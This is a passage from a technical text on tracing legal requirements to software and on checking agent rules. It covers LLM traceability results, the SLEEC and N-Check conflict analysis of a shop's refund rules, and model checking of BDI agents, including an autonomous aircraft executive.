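Alturayeif and colleagues used a dataset of 1,064 healthcare requirements and ten HIPAA provisions. Only 78 of the 10,640 possible pairs are true links. For each pair, their program prompts a language model to answer yes or no to whether the requirement satisfies the provision. The prompt also gives the model the role of a traceability expert, mentions the healthcare setting and includes one linked and one unlinked pair as solved examples. Precision was 0.41 and recall 0.84 (F2 of 0.69), compared with 0.12 and 0.39 for a traditional method based on word matching.

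At those rates, the program would propose about 160 links in the whole dataset. About 66 would be correct, and it would miss another 12 correct links. If an analyst needs a minute per pair, checking the proposed links takes less than three hours. Finding the 12 missed links means reading the other 10,480 pairs, which takes about 175 hours.

Missed links are also worse in a compliance audit. The company may be unable to show where its system meets a provision, or the missing link may hide a breach. Etezadi and colleagues imagine a requirement for a taxi app to collect personal information, with no mention of asking for consent. An engineer who linked this requirement to the GDPR's provision on consent would notice the omission, but the omission also makes the link hard to find.

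For the same reason, accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor measure here. A program that answered "no link" for every pair in the HIPAA dataset would be 99.3 per cent accurate but would find none of the links. *ReqToCode* cites an accuracy of 98.87 per cent for *TVR* (2025), a method for automotive requirements, but that figure comes from validating links and does not measure how many missing links the method would recover.

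Results also vary widely between datasets. Etezadi and colleagues trained a classifier, Kashif, that compares the meanings of whole sentences. It reached an F2 of about 63 per cent on HIPAA data, but found only 15 per cent of the links between 310 requirements and 26 GDPR provisions. They then wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which found 84 per cent of the links, with an F2 of 61 per cent. An analyst using this prompt would have to check about 9.5 per cent of the provisions, or two or three per requirement. When Alturayeif and colleagues ran the same prompt on their HIPAA dataset, recall was still 81 per cent, but precision was 8 per cent, meaning that more than nine in ten of the proposed links were false.

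Alturayeif and colleagues added one word to their prompt, asking whether a design element "directly" fulfils a requirement. On data from a NASA instrument, this raised GPT-4o mini's precision from 0.38 to 0.49 with no loss of recall. However, a later version of the prompt that also included the word led a small Llama model to reject nearly every pair. Their HIPAA score is also somewhat uncertain because they kept only 40 per cent of the pairs for the final test, including about 31 true links.

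These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones probably do better, but they still trade precision against recall, at least when linking requirements to code. Banerjee and colleagues tested GPT-5 on three software systems. The usual method searches for the 20 files most similar to a requirement, then asks a model about each. In iTrust, a healthcare system, the search found only 53.1 per cent of the true links, and no model could recover the rest. Part of the problem is that one requirement may involve several files. In a tourism system, six files together handle a visitor's feedback on a site, but existing methods found only the two whose vocabulary resembled the requirement.

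Banerjee and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5 all the code at once and told it to prefer false links to missed ones. Average recall was 80.9 per cent and average precision 17.8 per cent. For iTrust, its 2,119 suggestions included 245 of the 286 true links. They also tried a debate, in which one agent argues for links, another argues against them and a third decides. Precision rose to 24.5 per cent, but recall fell to 71.0 per cent. For an audit, the single agent looks like the better choice. Its suggestions came to 12.8 per cent of all possible pairs on average, which is tedious but feasible to review, whereas nobody will look for the links that the debate discarded.

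The level of detail in a requirement also affects how accurately a language model can link it. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to link nine goals of the Rust programming language project, and their more concrete task descriptions, to 80,642 developer messages. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 91 per cent of the model's top five suggestions were correct for the task descriptions and 73 per cent for the goals. The shop can likewise expect more help with "request the transfer within 10 days" than with "lose less money to fraud". Because they had no complete list of true links, they could not measure recall, the share of true links that the model found, which is the figure an auditor would most want to know.

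Even a correct link may only mean that two items concern the same subject. A requirement to repay customers within 14 days and one to repay them within 30 days match Article 13 equally well, so someone still has to read both the requirement and the article to check that they agree.

### When the legal text changes

Some languages for legal rules keep each rule close to its source. In Catala, which Denis Merigoux and colleagues designed for turning statutes into programs, the programmer copies the statute into the source file and writes the code for each article directly below its text. A lawyer can then compare the two, and when an article changes, the code to review is easy to find. In Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, an author can record the source clause in an annotation on the rule.

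*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes links from the law to an agent's conduct. The researchers used a language model to extract 150 provisions from eleven legal instruments in four jurisdictions. They stored each provision word for word, along with the kinds of unauthorised behaviour it could cover. They also grouped provisions by function, so rules on data minimisation from different jurisdictions appear together. A shop that sells in several countries could use the same grouping to link one component of its agent to a group of clauses. Storing the exact wording also lets a program easily detect changes by comparing it with the current text.

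The registry leaves out definitions and clauses about scope. That is reasonable for judging individual acts, but the shop should include them for impact analysis. If the legislator changed the definition of a distance contract, the shop would have to review most rows in the refund agent's matrix.

Paragraph numbers alone make poor links because they can change. The draft of HIPAA's security rule covered disaster recovery plans in §142.308(a)(3), and the final version covers them in §164.308(a)(7)(i). A link that contained only the old number would be broken, although the duty still exists.

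In 2012, Maxwell, Anton and Swire asked in *Managing Changing Compliance Requirements by Predicting Regulatory Evolution* whether engineers could tell which parts of a draft regulation would change. Knowing this would help companies start adapting their products before a rule is final. For example, the US health department published its final certification rule for electronic health records in July 2010, and doctors could apply for the related payments from January 2011. A software company that waited for the final text had less than six months to adapt its product, have it certified and install it.

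Maxwell and colleagues compared the draft and final versions of the HIPAA security rule and drew up five heuristics for predicting how drafters will change a rule. Drafters are likely to clarify ambiguous passages, define recurring concepts, and merge or distinguish different terms for the same thing. They are also likely to remove requirements that call for specific technologies or that a broader requirement already covers. For instance, the draft listed the kinds of access control that organisations could use, and the final version dropped the list.

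They then applied the heuristics to the draft certification rule. Nine of the 14 predicted changes happened, but so did 33 changes that the heuristics had not predicted, so precision was 0.64 and recall 0.21. Two of the wrong predictions concerned technical standards, which the department kept because it wanted different systems to be able to exchange data.

The framework was meant to let engineers start with the stable parts of a draft and leave the rest until later. The results give little support for this. The heuristics marked 137 statements as stable, and 104 of them (76 per cent) stayed the same. But 72 per cent of all the statements stayed the same, so an engineer who picked statements at random would have done almost as well. Maxwell and colleagues call the framework a preliminary effort, and it covers only two healthcare rules. On this evidence, a company would do better to keep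 good links between the rule and its software, so that it can revise the software quickly once the final text appears.

For this to work, a change in the text has to trigger some action. *Compliance Management for Federated Data Processing* (2026) finds that compliance tools based on language models mostly extract, explain or recommend duties, and are not connected to software deployment. The shop could add that connection fairly easily. Its release process could compare the text behind each row of the matrix with the law in force, and block a new version of the agent until someone has reviewed the rows that no longer match. A change in the law would still need its own alert, because the old version keeps running in the meantime.

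## How can a set of rules be checked for contradictions and gaps?

The shop's 14-day duty to repay can conflict with its 20-day fraud hold. To find such a conflict before a customer does, the shop can write its rules in a formal language and use a program to search for runs that satisfy them.

### The SLEEC language

SLEEC, the language used for the care robot's rules, is named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it expresses. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) define the language in full in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. They developed the syntax with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who found it more readable than if-then-else statements for rules with several exceptions.

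A specification first defines events and measures. An event happens at one moment, like `WithdrawalReceived`, while a measure is a value the agent can read at any time, like `amount`. The specification then lists the rules, in which `when` introduces the trigger, `then` the response and `within` the time limit. The keyword `unless` introduces an exception, and `otherwise` introduces a fallback for a response that misses its deadline.

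The language requires people to be precise. In the case studies, experts had to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with numbers. A prohibition also needs a time limit, because without one it would permanently disable one of the agent's capabilities.

The same rule can take many equivalent forms, which makes analysis harder. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, therefore convert every rule to a normalised form:

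```
rule  =  when e and p then chain
chain =  duty,  or  duty otherwise chain
duty  =  p ⇒ e within t,  or  p ⇒ not e within t
```

Here *e* is an event, *p* a condition on measures and *t* a time limit. Only a duty to do something can have a fallback.

The normalised form has no `unless`, because each exception becomes a condition. "When *e* then A unless *p* then B" turns into two rules, one for *e* without *p* that requires A, and one for *e* with *p* that requires B. If there are several exceptions, later ones override earlier ones. For example, a robot that helps people dress has to open the curtains on request, unless the user is underdressed, in which case it refuses, unless the user is also very distressed, in which case it opens them after all. Normalising this rule gives three:

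```
when Request and not distressed and not underdressed then Open within 60 seconds
when Request and not distressed and underdressed then Refuse within 30 seconds
when Request and distressed then Open within 60 seconds
```

Some earlier formalisations translate "unless" as a plain "or". That is too weak, since "the robot opens the curtains or the user is undressed" is true even if the robot opens them while the user is undressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) also points out that p ∨ q ∨ r is not equivalent to (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r), so the translation of a chain of exceptions depends on how someone groups them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives another translation into classical logic, which a program can use to check the rules for consistency and to work out an agent's duties in a given situation.

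A rule's meaning is defined over runs. A run is a finite list of moments, each with its events, the values of the measures and the time. If an event triggers a rule at time *s*, then "*e* within *t*" requires *e* to occur at some time from *s* to *s* + *t* inclusive, and "not *e* within *t*" requires *e* not to occur in that interval. A run that never triggers a rule satisfies it.

A rule's conditions are evaluated when the rule is triggered. The shop therefore cannot add "unless not `goodsBack`" to a rule that `WithdrawalReceived` triggers, because the goods are rarely back by then and the exception would excuse nearly every payment. The shop needs a second rule that the parcel's arrival triggers.

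### The refund conflict in numbers

For a customer who hands back the goods together with the withdrawal notice, two rules are enough:

```
Repay: when WithdrawalReceived and goodsBack then RefundPaid within 14 days
Hold:  when WithdrawalReceived and amount > 500 then not RefundPaid within 19 days
```

The hold has 19 days instead of 20 because the interval includes its last day, and the shop's policy allows payment on day 20.

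Suppose the refund is 600 euros and the notice arrives on day 0. `Repay` requires a payment on some day from 0 to 14, but `Hold` forbids payment on any day from 0 to 19. No day satisfies both rules, so every run breaks at least one. If the refund is 400 euros, `Hold` does not apply, and the agent can pay on any day up to day 14.

Shortening the hold fixes the rules. If payment is forbidden through day *h* and due by day *d*, where *h* < *d*, the agent has *d* − *h* days on which it can pay. With payment due by day 14, a hold through day 9 leaves five days, from day 10 to day 14. A hold through day 14 leaves none, although a manager might think that "hold for 14 days" and "pay within 14 days" are compatible.

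A fallback would also remove the conflict, but it would let the agent break the law. If the shop added "otherwise `ManagerInformed` within 1 day" to `Repay`, the agent could leave the customer unpaid, inform a manager on day 15 and pay on day 20. That run satisfies both rules but violates Article 13, which does not let a trader replace a refund with an internal message.

### Four kinds of fault

Feng and colleagues developed N-Check, a method that checks a set of SLEEC rules for conflict, redundancy, over-restriction and insufficiency. Checking only whether some run satisfies all the rules would be useless, because any set of SLEEC rules has such a run. For example, a run in which no customer ever withdraws satisfies both `Repay` and `Hold`.

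The simplest conflict is a rule that nobody can trigger without breaking some rule in the set. Neither of the shop's rules has this fault. A 400-euro refund can trigger `Repay` without a violation, and so can a 600-euro refund trigger `Hold` while the parcel is still in the post. The two rules clash only when the refund is large and the goods are back. This is a situational conflict, which exists when a history that has broken no rule so far triggers a rule and leaves no way to continue without a violation.

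Whether rules conflict can depend as much on what has already happened as on the refund amount. Suppose the shop adds a rule against account theft that bars refunds within 7 days of a password reset. A customer returns an 80-euro order on day 0 and resets their password on day 10. If the agent paid the refund on day 5, there is no conflict. If it has not yet paid, the rules conflict because it must pay by day 14 but may not pay before day 18.

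Situational conflicts are harder to detect because a checker must find a history from which every continuation fails. Satisfiability checking can establish that a history exists, but not that all its continuations fail. N-Check therefore searches for a history in which a duty is blocked, meaning that a prohibition the agent must observe covers all the time left for the required event, or the reverse.

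Every conflict that this search reports is real, but the search can miss some. Suppose the shop must start a review of each large refund by day 3, must not pay in the first three days, and must not pay within 20 days of starting a review. If the goods are back on day 0, the shop cannot avoid breaking a rule from that day on. But the search finds no blocked duty on day 0, because no review has started yet and so nothing blocks payment on days 4 to 14. In this small example, it would still find one when the review starts. Feng and colleagues call conflicts that depend on such later duties "transitive" and leave them to future work.

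A rule is redundant if the other rules already enforce it. If the shop promises every customer a refund within 10 days, the 14-day rule adds nothing to what the agent has to do. The shop should still keep the 14-day rule, because a manager could withdraw the 10-day promise, which is the shop's own policy, and then no remaining rule would enforce the legal limit.

Sometimes the shop wants a rule to be redundant. Suppose one rule has the agent request a transfer within 10 days of the notice, and another describes the payment service as completing each transfer within 3 days. Together they make "pay within 14 days" redundant. This is another form of the satisfaction argument D, S ⊨ R, so the shop can use the redundancy check to test whether its specification and domain assumptions guarantee the requirement.

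The other two faults involve aims that are not rules. A rule set is over-restrictive if it prevents something the system is supposed to do (a purpose), such as refunding a trusted customer 900 euros on the same day. It is insufficient if it permits something people want to prevent (a concern). For example, `Repay` and `Hold` both allow the agent to pay a customer whose identity it has not verified. Someone has to write the purpose or concern in SLEEC before it can be checked. The concern in this example is "exists `RefundPaid` and not `identityVerified`".

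| Fault | Question for the solver | Answer that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | Can a run trigger this rule and satisfy all the rules? | No |
| Situational conflict | Can a history that breaks no rule trigger this rule while its duty is blocked? | Yes |
| Redundancy | Can a run break this rule and satisfy all the others? | No |
| Over-restriction | Can a run achieve this purpose and satisfy all the rules? | No |
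| Insufficiency | Can a run contain this concern and satisfy all the rules? | Yes |

### From a proof to a diagnosis

N-Check translates the rules into first-order logic, with an object for each event and a time for each object. `Repay` becomes the statement that for every withdrawal *w* with the goods back, there is a payment *p* such that

w.time ≤ p.time ≤ w.time + 14

A solver called LEGOS then looks for a set of objects that makes all the statements true. According to *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025), it starts with a small collection of objects and builds two simpler versions of the problem, one too permissive and one too strict. The original problem has no solution if the permissive version has none, and it has a solution if the strict version has one. Otherwise, the solver adds objects and tries again.

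If there is no solution, LEGOS produces a proof. For a 600-euro refund with the goods back on day 0, the proof would go roughly like this:

1. There is a withdrawal at time 0, with `amount` at 600 and `goodsBack` true.
2. By `Repay`, there is a payment *p* with 0 ≤ p.time ≤ 14.
3. By `Hold`, no payment has a time from 0 to 19, so p.time must be greater than 19.
4. No number is both at most 14 and greater than 19.

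Such a proof is of little use to a lawyer or an ethicist, and in a real case it is much longer. The program therefore works backwards from the final contradiction and keeps only the statements that led to it. Because it records which part of which rule each statement came from, it can show the two rules and highlight the triggers and time limits responsible for the conflict.

Parts of the rules that the proof did not need stay unmarked, so the reader can see which changes would not help. For example, if one rule promises everybody a refund within 10 days and another promises card customers a refund within 14 days, the second is redundant. The proof uses the two time limits but not the condition about cards, so changing that condition would not remove the redundancy.

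An insufficient rule set has no such proof, because the solver has found a run that satisfies the rules. This run serves as the diagnosis. For example, it may show the agent paying 80 euros to an unverified customer. For a situational conflict, the program combines the two methods. It finds a history that leads to the conflict, adds this history to the rules as fact, and runs the solver again to get a proof showing why nothing can follow.

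### What N-Check found in practice

Feng and colleagues tried N-Check on nine case studies with a total of 233 rules. The systems included care robots, a drone that treats tree diseases, a hospital triage system and a program that checks data processing agreements against the GDPR. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules and reviewed them by hand before the analysis. The analysis took less than a minute per case study on a laptop.

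| Fault | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 |
| Redundancy | 8 |
| Over-restriction | 2 |
| Insufficiency | 38 |

These figures add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives a total of 62. The paper does not explain the difference, though someone may have mistakenly subtracted six other reports that the participants dismissed as spurious. A later paper on the same tool gives 40 faults for 233 rules, so the exact total is uncertain.

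Reading the rules was not enough to find these conflicts, because each involved two or three rules and arose only for particular values of two or three measures, out of the 20 to 33 in the case study. Few readers would try every combination of room temperature, consent and time since the last alarm. A careful reader would notice two rules that always contradict each other, but the participants had apparently already removed any such rules.

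Insufficiencies were found in all nine case studies and made up more than half of the confirmed faults, so the most common repair was to add a rule (60 per cent of changes), followed by refining one (23 per cent). These results depend on which concerns the participants thought to describe. The check for insufficiencies also produced the six spurious reports, because some descriptions were too general. Other cases took long discussions to settle, such as whether it is bad for patients to disconnect the sensors that track their health.

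All the participants co-wrote the paper, although the people who wrote the rules did not build the tool. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show how many of the faults the same people would have found with another day of reading. The number of faults the method missed is also unknown.

### Checking rules in pairs

Getir Yaman and colleagues describe an earlier method that compares two rules at a time. It translates each rule into a process in tock-CSP, a notation for systems that run side by side and synchronise on shared events. An event called "tock" marks one unit of time passing. A model checker runs the two processes together and looks for a deadlock, a state in which nothing more can happen, or a state in which time can pass but no other event can occur.

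One example is a firefighting drone. If its battery is low and the temperature is below 25 degrees, it must fly home within a minute. After sounding its alarm, it must not fly home for five minutes. The model checker found a run in which the battery runs low at 20 degrees, the drone sounds the alarm 13 seconds later, and after another 47 seconds there is a deadlock, because the minute is over and the drone has to fly home, but the second rule still forbids it.

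Checking rules two at a time cannot find every fault. For example, the redundancy that follows from the 10-day request and the 3-day transfer can be found only by checking three rules together.

The two methods can also disagree about the same pair of rules. In another example, when the battery is low, one rule requires the drone to fly home and the other requires it to sound an alarm. Both rules mention both events, and in the tock-CSP translation each rule blocks the other events it mentions until its own required response occurs. The model checker therefore reports a conflict, but under N-Check's definitions there is none, since the drone can sound the alarm and fly home. An organisation should find out what counts as a conflict in its tool before relying on the result.

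Long deadlines are a practical problem for tock-CSP. The tool counts one tock per second, so a 14-day limit is 1,209,600 tocks. In tests with up to 21 rules, whose deadlines were mostly in minutes, checking for conflicts and redundancies took at most about 38 minutes on a large server. When Getir Yaman and colleagues made every deadline eight times longer, the redundancy check of the largest set did not finish within six hours. Letting one tock stand for a day would help the shop, but the tool did not support this. N-Check treats a deadline as a number in an inequality, so 14 days is in principle no harder to check than 14 seconds.

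The pairwise method still found many faults. It reported 8 conflicts and 22 redundancies in 17 rules for the drone, and it reported 3 conflicts and 6 redundancies in 21 rules for a dressing robot. The experts confirmed all of them. They also liked seeing two rules at a time, because looking for problems in a whole set can be overwhelming. Engineers can also use the same translation to check an agent's design. Calinescu and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, which seems right for a rule set small enough to run through both.

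### Tools for people who are not engineers

In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) turned N-Check into an editor for writing and checking rules. Users of an earlier version had struggled with misspelt names and undefined events, which the tool did not flag. They also had to read the values of every measure at every moment of a conflict. The new version completes names as the user types, marks errors, and shows only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules, which removed more than 80 per cent of the values.

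A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor tried both versions on different case studies. On average, they resolved conflicts about 43 per cent faster and insufficiencies about 52 per cent faster with the new version, but averages from four people mean little. The doctor, using the old version, resolved one conflict faster than either of the two people who used the new version on the same case. Part of the gain also came from automatic name completion.

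The tool gives less help with insufficiency. It lists the rules that mention the events in question, so the user can decide whether to change one or write a new one. This worked when the list had three rules, but with nine it was not much better than reading the whole set.

*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) adds a language model to the pairwise method. The model checker outputs only a list of events and tocks. The language model receives this list, the rules, their formal semantics and a description of the system. It then describes the conflict as a scenario in ordinary language and suggests two repairs.

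In a small study, experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to repair rule sets with deliberate faults. Working by hand, each of two groups resolved two of the four problems. With the language model, both groups resolved all four, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25. Some of the model's suggestions contained syntax errors.

Syntax errors do little harm, because the tool rejects the rule. A wrong repair that leaves the rules consistent is more dangerous. If the language model suggested deleting `Repay`, the model checker would find no conflict in the remaining rules, but the shop's policy would then be to pay large refunds late. Someone who knows where each rule came from should approve every change.

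### Deciding which rule gives way

A solver can find the refund conflict but can't determine which rule should be removed. Removing either `Hold` or `Repay` makes the remaining rules consistent, and neither formula records that one rule comes from a legislator and the other from a manager.

Lawyers have long used three principles for such cases. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) defines them as *lex superior* (the rule from the higher authority prevails), *lex posterior* (the later rule prevails) and *lex specialis* (the more specific rule prevails). A program can apply them if it knows the source, date and scope of each rule. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) discusses an example in which the sources and dates are unknown, so only the third principle is available. This is another reason to record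 each rule's source and date in the trace links.

The principles for deciding which rule takes priority can contradict each other. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* describes the case of Bob, a foreigner who applied to join an army to obtain citizenship. The army relied on the higher-ranking Article 51, while Bob argued that Law 91 of 1992 dealt specifically with cases like his. They disagreed only about which provision took priority, not about the facts or what the provisions meant.

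The shop's rules raise the same difficulty for a program. `Repay` has the higher source, but `Hold` is more specific about the amount and may well be newer. A lawyer would have little trouble choosing `Repay`, because a trader cannot escape a statutory duty by writing a narrower rule of its own. A program that looked at specificity first would choose `Hold`, and the shop would break the law. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) notes that programs commonly apply the principles repeatedly until no conflicts remain, so someone has to choose the order of the principles carefully.

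Another option is to state the priority between two rules directly. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a literature review, describes compliance languages that support such rankings. If two rules lead to opposite conclusions, the higher-ranked rule's conclusion stands. If neither ranks higher, neither conclusion follows. This avoids a contradiction, but the agent still has to decide whether to pay the customer by day 14.

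Numbers can replace rankings. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, give each goal a value and each rule a penalty for breaking it. The agent chooses the plan with the highest total:

utility = values of the goals achieved − penalties for the rules broken

In the earthquake scenario, running a hospital is worth 25, and failing to stop the water supply after detecting poison carries a penalty of 10. If the agent could run the hospital only by continuing to supply the water, the formula would favour doing so, with a utility of 15. The arithmetic is correct, but the penalty is far too low, and only a person who understands what poisoned water does would notice. The formula also lets an agent break a legal duty whenever the benefit outweighs the penalty, which few regulators would accept.

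Some conflicts are between values rather than legal sources. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (2025), Townsend, Parnell and colleagues consider an agent that gives people medication. If somebody refuses a dose, respecting their autonomy conflicts with preventing harm, and what the agent should do may depend on how urgent the medication is. The paper proposes mapping the decision step by step with the people it affects, then writing the outcome as a rule with exceptions. The checker can test the new rule against the others, but people have to judge the urgency.

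A good decision can be a compromise between the conflicting rules. In the body-sensor case that Silva Junior and colleagues studied, the tool traced the conflicting rules back to the goals they served, and the participants wrote new rules that took account of both goals. In the shop example, a shorter hold would also take account of both goals.

### What a "consistent" verdict leaves unproved

The checker itself may have errors. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* reports "a few soundness bugs" in the translation LEGOS-SLEEC uses, found while translating SLEEC checks for a different solver, cvc5. Both translations then went through several rounds of corrections. Feng and colleagues had published a proof sketch for the earlier translation, but a proof on paper does not cover every line of the program. Running important rule sets through two independent solvers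 is a sensible precaution.

A solver also treats different names as different events. In the dressing robot study, several experts wrote the same rule with different names for the robot's capabilities and then had to align the names. Suppose the shop's lawyer writes `RefundPaid` and its fraud team writes `MoneyReleased` for the same event. The solver can then satisfy both rules for a 600-euro refund by including the first event and leaving out the second, so it does not detect the conflict.

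A set of rules is consistent if at least one run satisfies all of them, even if that run depends on luck. Suppose the shop changes its hold so that the agent may not request a transfer before day 13. A transfer can take up to three days, so a customer might not have the money until day 16. The rules are still consistent, even with the three-day limit added as a rule, because a run with a same-day transfer satisfies them all. The redundancy check does find the problem. It tests whether the other rules guarantee payment by day 14, and the solver returns a run in which the money arrives on day 16.

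The same applies to what customers do. A rule that the parcel must arrive within 14 days of the notice is consistent because in some runs it does, but the agent cannot make a customer go to the post office. Consistency also does not imply that the agent will choose a run that satisfies the rules when several runs are open to it. Engineers have to establish that separately, from the agent's design or its behaviour.

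## How can an agent's design be proved to follow the rules?

If engineers write an agent's decision logic explicitly, they can use model checking to prove that no run of its design breaks a rule.

### Agents with beliefs, goals and plans

Many agents with explicit logic follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. Beliefs are the information the agent has stored about its surroundings, and they may be false. Desires, which programmers usually call goals, are the conditions it is supposed to bring about. Intentions are the goals it is currently working on. These words are metaphors for parts of a program and don't imply that the agent has a mind. The design is useful for verification because an engineer can see which beliefs led to which action.

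A plan consists of a triggering event, a guard (a condition on the agent's beliefs or goals) and a list of steps. A very small refund agent might have only one plan:

```
+goodsBack : noticeReceived  <-  requestTransfer, +transferRequested
```

The plus sign marks a new belief. When the agent learns that the goods are back, and already believes the customer has sent a withdrawal notice, it requests the transfer and records the request.

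The model checker needs the agent's program, its initial beliefs and goals, and a list of the beliefs that can arrive from outside. It needs no information about how customers behave or how long the post takes. Whenever the agent looks for new information, the checker tries every combination of those outside beliefs. Two possible beliefs give four combinations and ten give 1,024, and the agent may look for information many times in one run. Engineers call this growth state explosion, and it is the main limit on model checking.

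The engineer writes the property in linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about time, with an extra symbol for belief:

□( B noticeReceived ∧ B goodsBack → ◇ B transferRequested )

The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on", ◇ means "now or at some later moment", and B means "the agent believes". Whenever the agent believes that it has both the notice and the goods, it must sooner or later believe that it has requested the transfer.

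The small refund agent fails this check, and the counterexample is a run with three steps:

1. The parcel arrives. The agent adds the belief `goodsBack`, but it has no notice yet, so the guard is false and the plan does not start.
2. The notice arrives. The agent adds `noticeReceived`, but no plan has this event as its trigger.
3. The agent waits forever.

An engineer who expects the notice to come first might never test this case. A second plan, triggered by the notice and guarded by `goodsBack`, would fix the fault, but if the notice and the parcel arrive together, both plans may start and the agent may request two transfers. The checker would report this only if someone had written a property that forbids it.

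### Verifying decisions instead of outcomes

The property above concerns what the agent believes and does, and does not cover whether the customer receives the money. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster, who worked together at the University of Liverpool, chose this restriction deliberately. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, explain the method in detail. Engineers would normally express a safety requirement as

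□ ¬bad

which means that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

□ B ¬bad

which means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening.

One reason for this is that the physical world has too many possible states to search. A model of it needs many assumptions, and even the people who built the model can overlook some of them. Another reason is that the agent often replaces a human pilot or operator, so the useful question is whether it makes the decisions a competent person would make with the same information.

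This approach fits the satisfaction argument D, S ⊨ R. Model checking establishes S, the agent's part. The domain assumptions, D, include that the sensors report correctly and that the motors carry out the agent's commands. Engineers have to justify those assumptions by other means.

The formula □ B ¬bad requires the agent always to believe that nothing is wrong, whereas □ ¬B bad only requires it never to believe that something is wrong. An agent with a dead sensor could satisfy the second, weaker formula by having no belief about the danger at all. Dennis and colleagues write the stronger formula but explain it in words that fit the weaker one, so it is worth checking which one a proof used.

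### The Rules of the Air

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) applies this method to a simulated uncrewed aircraft. A BDI agent called the Executive makes the pilot's decisions. It queries the aircraft's subsystems in turn about fuel, position, nearby aircraft and messages from air traffic control, and decides when to taxi, take off, change route or avoid a collision. A separate flight control system operates the engines and control surfaces.

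The model checker, Agent JPF, runs the Executive's actual program instead of a separate model of it. This removes the risk that the program and its model differ, but it makes the search much slower.

Webster and colleagues wrote 23 properties. Eight come from the Rules of the Air, which are part of UK aviation law. The other 15 are based on interviews with experts and concern airmanship, the good practice that people expect from a competent pilot beyond the written rules.

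One of the Rules of the Air forbids flying "closer than 500 feet to any person, vessel, vehicle or structure" without written permission from the aviation authority. It is a rule about low flying. The rule about other aircraft gives no distance and only forbids flying close enough to create a danger of collision. Webster and colleagues assumed that 500 feet would be a safe distance from other aircraft too, and applied the limit throughout the flight. Their formula, slightly shortened, is

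□( B alert500 ∧ airborne → ◇ B emergencyAvoid )

Here `alert500` is a warning from the collision sensor that another aircraft may come within 500 feet. `airborne` stands for five conditions, which exclude waiting, taxiing at either airport, take-off and landing. The checker confirmed that the Executive always responds to the warning by switching to its `emergencyAvoid` phase. This does not show that the aircraft stay 500 feet apart, because the model contains no distances.

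Webster and colleagues therefore built a second model, with the position, heading and speed of both aircraft, and reduced the Executive to the plans it needs for avoiding collisions. The other aircraft flies straight towards it at the same altitude and never turns. The property became

□ ¬B separationUnsafe

In this model, the agent gains the belief `separationUnsafe` only if the distance falls below 500 feet. The checker varied the range of the collision sensor from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the property held for all 1,001 values.

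They then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in the model but within 820 feet in the simulator. The distances differed partly because the aircraft turned instantly in the model but at 0.83 degrees per second in the simulator. Adding this turn rate to the model reduced its distance to 929 feet, and the property still held for every sensor range.

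The model still overestimated the passing distance by 109 feet. This error is harmless at 929 feet, but with a shorter sensor range the aircraft starts its turn later and passes closer. A distance of 550 feet in the model would pass the check but might correspond to about 440 feet in the simulator. Webster and colleagues report the comparison only for the longest range.

Adding physical detail can also make a check less thorough. In the simple model, the checker tries the collision warning both on and off. In the detailed model, the warning depends on where the other aircraft flies. If that aircraft never comes near, the checker never examines what the agent does after a warning. Webster and colleagues suggest using several models with different levels of detail.

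### A fault that simulation missed

The most convincing result concerns fuel. If the Executive keeps an old fuel reading alongside a new one, it may approve a route for which it has too little fuel. One property therefore requires it to delete every reading eventually:

□( B fuel(level, L, N) → ◇ ¬B fuel(level, L, N) )

L is the amount of fuel and N is the number of the reading. The checker found a violation after 28 states, in under six minutes. In the counterexample, the aircraft had landed and parked at Sumburgh airport, but the Executive still had its second reading, 200 litres. The program received a fuel reading at three points in the flight and deleted one at two of them, but the plans for taxiing at the start lacked the deletion.

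After the programmers added the deletion, the model checker explored 365 states in just under two hours and found no error. The flight simulations had missed the fault because the aircraft always had enough fuel for the scenario. However, they had revealed the unrealistic turns, which the model checker could not have found, so there is a good case for using both.

Some of the other properties are much weaker than the requirements they formalise. One rule tells a pilot to turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on, another to take all possible measures against a collision, and a third not to fly dangerously close. All three became the same formula, under which the Executive switches to `emergencyAvoid` if it believes that another aircraft is on a collision course. The formula omits the right turn because a separate route planner chooses the direction, and the proof assumes that the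 planner chooses correctly.

Similarly, the requirement to pay attention to air traffic control became □◇ B polled(atc), which means the agent keeps asking the radio subsystem for messages. An agent that asked once an hour would satisfy it. Anyone who relies on the 23 proofs should therefore read the formulas as well as the rules they came from.

### Checking a design against SLEEC rules

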